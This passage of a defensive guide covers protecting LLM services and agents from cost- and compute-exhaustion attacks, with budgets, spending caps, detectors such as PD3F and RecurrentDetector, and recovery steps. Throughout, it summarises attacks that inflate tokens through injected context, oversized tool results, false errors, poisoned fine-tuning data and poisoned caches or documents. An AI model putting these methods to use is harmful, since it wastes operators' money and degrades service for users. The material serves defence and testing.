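4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can restart it from the last confirmed state, without the suspect text. All restarts in a run share a separate pool of 10% of the run's tokens, with at most three attempts.

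The budget for a subtask is:

budget = 1.02 × max(reference demand, worst-case tokens for the first call)

The researchers calculate the reference demand from honest training runs. They find the most demanding subtask in each task, take the 95th percentile of those subtasks' demands across tasks, and adjust it by the method's prediction error on tasks left out of the calculation. Tokens spent, reserved and unspent always add up to the run's overall cap, so the run can't exceed it as long as the assumptions hold.

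Chen, Lyu and colleagues ran the system on 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated service tasks. The tasks covered airlines, retail, telecoms, banking and a small mock domain. They gave a comparison agent the same subtasks but no budgets, completion checks or restarts. Without an attack, the limits did little harm overall. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks with or without them, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with them and 83% without. Total token use changed by less than 2% on either model.

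The team then tried three attacks at four strengths each. The first added as many as four 128 KiB messages to the agent's context, the second put up to 512 KiB of repetitive text in a tool result, and the third caused as many as four tool calls to fail with false time-out errors. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens per task, no limits | Tokens per task, with limits | Saving | Tasks completed |
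|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% without limits, 43% with |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with limits |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% without limits, 48% with |

The savings on DeepSeek were about 14%, 74% and 8%, in the same order.

The largest saving came against the attack that is probably easiest to stop. A limit on the size of tool results might have prevented most of the damage, but the team didn't test one separately. The saving against false errors was small partly because that attack was weak, raising the unprotected agent's token use by only about a fifth. A real attacker who controlled a tool could keep returning errors as long as the agent kept calling it, and a budget should save more in that case.

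The limits saved tokens against the added messages but caused about 18 more of the 127 tasks to fail. They would have done far more harm without restarts. Averaged over all strengths, Qwen completed 58%, 64% and 55% of tasks under the three attacks with restarts available, but only 21%, 23% and 31% without them. A strict budget with no way to recover can therefore help an attacker who wants tasks to fail.

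The method is harder to apply to open-ended research or programming, which may have no fixed list of subtasks and no database record that proves a subtask is complete. The published formula for setting budgets also needs at least 19 training tasks, and it treats any task the agent failed as having unlimited demand. The mock domain had only three training tasks, and the agents failed about half the banking tasks in the test set, so it isn't clear how the team set budgets for those two domains.

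### From one run to the whole service

A cap on each run doesn't limit how many runs there are. If each run can cost at most $0.50, each account can start 20 runs a day and the service has 1,000 accounts, the possible loss is:

$0.50 × 20 × 1,000 = $10,000 a day

Every limit in this example is working. Normal use would cost $400 a day, based on the 8,000 daily runs in the earlier log at an average of 5 cents each.

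A daily spending cap on each account can reduce the possible loss further. The two limits above already hold an account to $10 a day, but few honest users would start 20 expensive runs, so the cap can be lower. If 99.9% of accounts spend less than $2 a day, a $2 cap reduces the worst case to $2,000 and interrupts about one honest account a day. The cap also limits scheduled jobs that keep starting new runs, each with a fresh run budget. It doesn't stop an attacker from opening more accounts, and it cuts off the service's heaviest honest users.

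Forcepoint recommends a separate budget for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. With a budget for each key, a stolen key can't use up a whole company's allowance. An account that automatically buys more credit has no effective cap, as Albergotti's Codex bill showed.

Only a spending cap on the whole service limits the total loss no matter how many accounts an attacker opens. Suppose the operator sets the cap at $1,000 a day, which is 2.5 times normal use. Once that is spent, the service stops for everyone. If each account has a $10 limit, an attacker with 100 accounts could use up the day's budget before most customers wake up. Lowering the limit to $2 would raise the number of accounts needed to 500.

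Reserving part of the budget for each customer makes such an attack less harmful. The operator could reserve 60 cents a day for each of the 1,000 accounts, $600 in total, and put the other $400 in a shared pool for anyone who needs more. An attacker with 100 accounts could spend their $60 and empty the pool, but the other 900 accounts would still have enough for about 12 ordinary runs each. Customers with larger tasks would have to wait until the next day, unless the operator added money.

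The shared pool is easier to exhaust than the original budget. With a limit of $10 per account, each hostile account can take $9.40 from the pool, so 43 accounts can empty it. Reserves also stop working if anyone can create accounts freely. An attacker who opened 10,000 more would raise the total reserved to $6,600, far above the service cap. As with shares of server capacity, the operator can give new accounts less, for example by having them share one small pool instead of giving each its own reserve. Honest new users would then lose access first in an attack.

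Releasing a daily budget by the hour shortens each outage. An even split of $1,000 a day gives about $42 an hour. If an attacker used up one hour's share, service would resume at the start of the next hour, though the attacker could use up that share too. Busy hours would need more than an even share.

The operator also has to decide who can raise each limit. Zhang, Xia and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which nobody can loosen a limit set at a higher level. The provider would set an overall limit, the operator would divide it among applications, and users could choose tighter limits for their own tasks.

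When the main budget runs out, the operator can still offer a reduced service. OWASP recommends keeping part of a system working under heavy load instead of letting all of it fail. On Haiku 5.5, the ordinary question costs 0.035 cents instead of 1.4, so a separate reserve of $10 would pay for about 28,000 simple answers. That reserve also needs account limits, or the attacker can spend it too.

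## Detecting an attack and restoring service

An attacker who stays within every limit can still slow a service, waste part of its budget or spoil its answers for weeks. To notice this, an operator has to know what normal use looks like and watch for the changes each kind of harm causes.

| Harm | Signals | Harmless causes of the same signals |
|---|---|---|
| Slow service | Full memory, a growing queue, interrupted replies | A busy day, or several people with long documents |
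| High bills | More tokens per completed task, more tool calls per request | Harder tasks, or a new model that reasons for longer |
| Endless runs | Repeated phrases or tool calls, no progress | An agent waiting for a slow job |
| Worthless answers | More wrong answers to test questions | A faulty update |

### Memory and queues

vLLM's *Metrics* lists what the serving program measures, including how full the KV cache is, how many requests are running or waiting, and the time to first token. According to vLLM's *Production Metrics*, it also counts preemptions. A full cache may only mean that the server is busy. If the queue and the number of preemptions are rising too, the server is probably short of memory, as in the Fill and Squeeze tests.

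An alarm based only on the time to first token can miss some of the delay an attack causes. When vLLM preempts a reply that has already begun, the delay appears as a longer gap between tokens.

vLLM also records whether each reply ended with an end token or at the length cap, so an operator can calculate the stall rate of live traffic. It labels these measurements with the model's name, which doesn't identify the customer. To find the account or document behind a change, the operator needs its own log of requests.

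### Tokens spent without progress

An operator can look for waste by dividing the tokens a service uses by the number of tasks it completes. Suppose it normally uses 40 million tokens a day on 8,000 tasks, an average of 5,000 each. If use rises to 60 million because customers complete 12,000 tasks, the average stays at 5,000. If they still complete only 8,000, it rises to 7,500. A single run of a million tokens would add only 125 to the normal average, so the operator should also look at the runs and accounts that use the most tokens.

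In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend counting an agent's steps and tool calls per request and checking for repeated attempts to make the same call. They also suggest looking for accounts that cost far more than usual without completing more tasks. One possible cause is a customer who adds a different random string to each copy of a question, so that no copy matches an entry in the answer cache.

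The paper argues for these signals but doesn't test them. One of its example thresholds, 100,000 tokens per request, would be too low for many agents. The harmless 100-turn run in the earlier worked example read 5.15 million tokens.

Comparing tool calls can reveal an agent that keeps repeating a failed search, but an attacker's tool can make each call slightly different. A check on progress is harder to evade. The software could raise an alarm after ten calls without a change in any confirmed result, such as an order's status or the number of tests a program passes. An agent waiting for a slow job would also trigger the alarm, so a sensible first response is to make the agent wait longer between calls.

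### Test questions with known answers

Uptime doesn't measure the quality of answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the infrastructure faults mentioned earlier, which degraded answers while the service kept running. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August 2025, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions.

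Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. It traces complaints to three changes in Anthropic's products and says the underlying model service was unaffected. Internal use and testing didn't reproduce the problems at first. Broader tests later showed that a system prompt change, which included an instruction to keep replies short, had lowered one score by 3%.

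Neither case was an attack, but someone who poisoned an answer cache or a document store could cause the same confusing mixture of good and bad replies. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An operator can do this by regularly sending questions with known answers through the finished product, including its cache and document store, since testing the model alone would have missed the Claude Code faults.

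The operator needs more questions to detect a smaller decline. With a standard statistical test, about 33 questions in each round give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% correct to 55%. Detecting a fall from 85% to 82% takes about 2,400 per round. Repeating the same questions and comparing each one's results between rounds reduces these numbers.

The operator also has to spread the questions across accounts and servers. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, there is a 55% chance that it will affect at least one of 100 questions. But Anthropic's faulty routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so 100 questions from one test account might all have gone to a healthy server.

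Poisoning may affect only one subject, so the test set should include the questions that customers currently ask most. The operator should also keep the test questions private, because an attacker who knew them could avoid detection by leaving their answers unchanged.

### What perplexity filters miss

Some defenders try to recognise hostile prompts by their perplexity, or how surprising the text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

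perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A filter that blocks text with very high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, works well against optimised gibberish. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to score prompts and measured an average perplexity of 14.6 for normal requests and 5,104 for gibberish. But AutoDoS prompts, which are written in ordinary language, averaged only 3.4, so any limit low enough to block them would also block most normal requests.

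A lower threshold creates a different problem. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compare ordinary text and code with repetitive prompts that overload a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

| Prompt length in tokens | Ordinary text | Code | Repetitive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.4 | 11.8 | 1.98 |
| 512 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 1.10 |
| 2,048 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 8,192 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 1.21 |

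Huang and colleagues conclude that a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also reject legitimate code. These averages don't quite prove that, since a threshold of 2 would separate all the attack averages from the legitimate ones. The table doesn't show how widely individual prompts vary, so we can't tell how much legitimate code falls below 2. Still, a threshold high enough to catch AutoDoS would almost certainly reject a lot of code.

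Perplexity also depends on length. A 50-token message in ordinary language scores about eight times as high as a long one, so one threshold can't suit both. The filter also has to run its own model on every request before the main model can start, which adds to the delay the operator is trying to prevent.

### Other detectors

An operator can instead ask a model whether a request or a reply looks like an attack. In the PD3F tests on three small models, checking requests caught all the AutoDoS prompts but none from P-DoS, the attack that poisons fine-tuning data. Checking replies caught every P-DoS case but only 0% to 50% of the AutoDoS cases, depending on the model. Using both checks would cover more attacks, but it adds two model calls to each request, and the second comes after the compute for the reply has already been used.

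*Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes RecurrentDetector, which looks for loops by recording which neurons are active for each token and comparing that pattern with those for earlier tokens. The closest match is about 85% identical in normal text and above 95% in a loop. Once a reply reaches a set length, such as 400 tokens, a small classifier uses these matches to decide whether to stop it. Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds.

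On average, RecurrentDetector caught 82.9% of loops and wrongly flagged 2.59% of normal replies. It caught every loop on one Vicuna model but only half on Llama 2 13B. It needs access to the model's internals, so it suits operators that run open models. Operators also don't have to work out whether a loop was deliberate, since the reply is useless either way.

Loop detection misses attacks that keep producing new text. Li and colleagues found that a simpler check for repeated phrases barely helped against ThinkTrap, and NaturalSloth's tests also showed serious gaps in existing defences.

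### PD3F

Most published methods for shortening replies aim to save computation in ordinary use, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of computation-wasting attacks. PD3F, by some of the same researchers, is one of the few designed to defend against attacks. Its first stage decides whose request to run next, and its second shortens replies to suspicious accounts.

For each request, PD3F records the running time, peak memory, peak processor use, input length and output length. From these it calculates two scores. The first measures how much the request consumed compared with an average honest one:

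consumption = size of (time, processor use, output length) ÷ size of the honest average

"Size" here is the square root of the sum of the squares. The second score measures how closely the request's pattern of time, memory, input and output resembles the honest pattern. If both scores are normal, the account's reputation improves. If only one is abnormal, the reputation falls slightly, and if both are, it falls sharply. The scheduler serves the accounts with the best reputations first, and accounts that have waited a long time gradually regain their reputation.

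Both scores include the length of the reply, which PD3F can measure only after the request has run. An account's first attack therefore gets through, and the penalty applies to its later requests. New accounts start with a fresh reputation, so an attacker can avoid the penalty by opening more accounts.

In the second stage, reputation determines how long a reply can grow before PD3F intervenes:

threshold = L_min + (reputation ÷ starting reputation) × (L_max − L_min)

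L_max is the normal length cap, and L_min is usually twice the average length of a reply to a legitimate request. If those replies average 400 tokens and the cap is 4,096, an account with half its starting reputation has a threshold of 800 + 0.5 × 3,296 = 2,448 tokens. Beyond that threshold, PD3F makes the end token more likely, especially if the reply repeats itself. Unlike a hard cap, this gives the model a chance to finish its sentence.

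Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F with AutoDoS, P-DoS and optimised gibberish on six models:

- Llama 3.1 8B and 70B
- Mistral 7B
- Qwen2.5 7B and 72B
- a medium-sized Qwen2.5 model, which the paper lists as both 14B and 32B

In most tests, honest users completed more than four times as many requests per second as when the server took requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. The time to process all requests fell by nearly half.

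These gains may be smaller on a real service. The test server handled one request at a time, a setting the team chose to make the defence as effective as possible. Current servers use continuous batching instead, so there may be less delay for the defence to remove. The researchers also didn't compare PD3F with a scheduler that counts tokens, such as the Virtual Token Counter.

Without an attack, five of the models took between 20% less and 5% more time than when they handled requests in order of arrival, while Llama 70B took 67% longer.

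The tests also provide little evidence about honest users who want long replies. The ordinary requests came from sets of school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments didn't include normal requests for long text, which might score high on consumption.

### Why most alarms are false

PD3F's "false prediction rate" averaged about 1% across the three attacks. The team defines this as the share of alarms that were false, which depends on how common attacks are in the test. A false-alarm rate normally means the share of legitimate requests that trigger an alarm. The two rates can differ greatly on a real service, where attacks may be rare.

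Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests.

| | Requests | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Honest requests | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and checking them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,500. If RecurrentDetector had its average error rates on the same traffic, and every attack caused a loop, it would raise 83 true alarms and about 25,900 false ones.

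Requiring two detectors to agree helps if their mistakes are unrelated. With two detectors as good as the one in the example, about 90 attacks and 100 honest requests would trigger both. In practice, a long mathematics problem may trigger both detectors by mistake, so the improvement would be smaller.

Counting alarms by account can help more. If all 100 attacks come from one account, that account triggers about 95 alarms, while an honest account with 100 requests triggers one on average. An honest customer who always asks for long replies would trigger more. This approach fails when the attacker spreads requests over many accounts, or plants text in a document that other people's agents read. In the second case, the alarms come from the victims' accounts, so the operator should also count alarms by document and by tool.

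### Choosing a response

When an alarm is uncertain, the operator should choose a response that is easy to reverse and does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, the operator can lower a request's priority, which doesn't affect an honest user when the server has spare capacity. The operator can also slow down new requests or ask the user to confirm before a long run continues. These measures mainly protect a shared server. An operator that pays by the token may also need to lower the limits on reply length or reasoning, which is more likely to affect an honest user's answer.

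Blocking needs much better evidence. In the example above, blocking every flagged request would stop 95 attacks and refuse 9,999 legitimate requests. Even if each attack would have cost $6.56, the price of the most expensive Opus 5.5 request in the earlier calculation, blocking would save only $623, so it would be worthwhile only if each wrongful refusal cost the business less than about 6 cents.

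Before closing an account or permanently deleting a document, the operator should have evidence that doesn't depend on a detector that could be wrong. For example, the owner may have confirmed that someone stole a key, or the model may repeatedly refuse to answer when a certain document is present and answer normally without it. The operator can stop a run that has used up its budget without judging intent, because the hard limit applies to everyone.

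Undoing a recent change is often reasonable even without proof that it caused the problem. In September 2025, Anthropic couldn't reproduce one of its bugs on Sonnet 4 but reversed the suspected change anyway.

### Restoring service

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises stopping continuing harm first, using measures that the operator can reverse. Someone needs the authority to do this at night or at a weekend. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives an example in which an engineer takes the model offline and the person in charge of the incident is accountable for that step. An operator can then restore service in this order:

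1. **Stop the affected runs.** This includes unfinished model calls, scheduled jobs and background processes.
2. **Revoke stolen or exposed keys and issue new ones.** Otherwise the attacker can start new runs as quickly as the operator stops the old ones.
3. **Preserve the logs before changing anything else.** Microsoft warns that the same prompt may produce a different output the next day, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the attack. Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends recording prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to memory before any incident. The operator should also save copies of suspect documents and the settings in use.
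4. **Remove contaminated documents and memories.** Records of who added each entry help to find others from the same source. The operator also has to delete cached answers and summaries based on the bad text, or they may bring the problem back.
5. **Restore a model version known to work.** The system prompt and other settings should return to their last good state too. An operator that rents its model may be able to select an earlier version or switch to another provider.
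6. **Run the test questions again.** The scores should match those from before the attack. The operator should also repeat the attack on a separate copy of the system, enough times to catch a weakness that appears only occasionally.

Customers should return gradually, because many will retry failed requests at once and could overload the server again.

### An acceptance test

An operator can rehearse all of this before launch and after major changes. The figures in this table are examples, and the spending caps come from the previous section.

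| Harm | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow service | One account requests very long replies while others ask ordinary questions | 99% of the ordinary questions get a first token within 5 seconds |
| High bills | Code that stands in for the model keeps requesting tool calls and reporting made-up costs, and one account starts as many runs as it can | Each run stops by $0.50, and the account stops by $2 for the day |
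| Endless runs | An agent starts a scheduled job and a background process, and the operator then stops the run | Nothing from the run is still active a minute later |
| Worthless answers | A tester plants a bad document and a bad cached answer in a copy of the product | The next round of test questions raises an alarm, and scores return to normal after recovery |
| Defences that harm honest users | Testers run long legitimate tasks with every limit and detector switched on | At least 99% finish with a useful answer |
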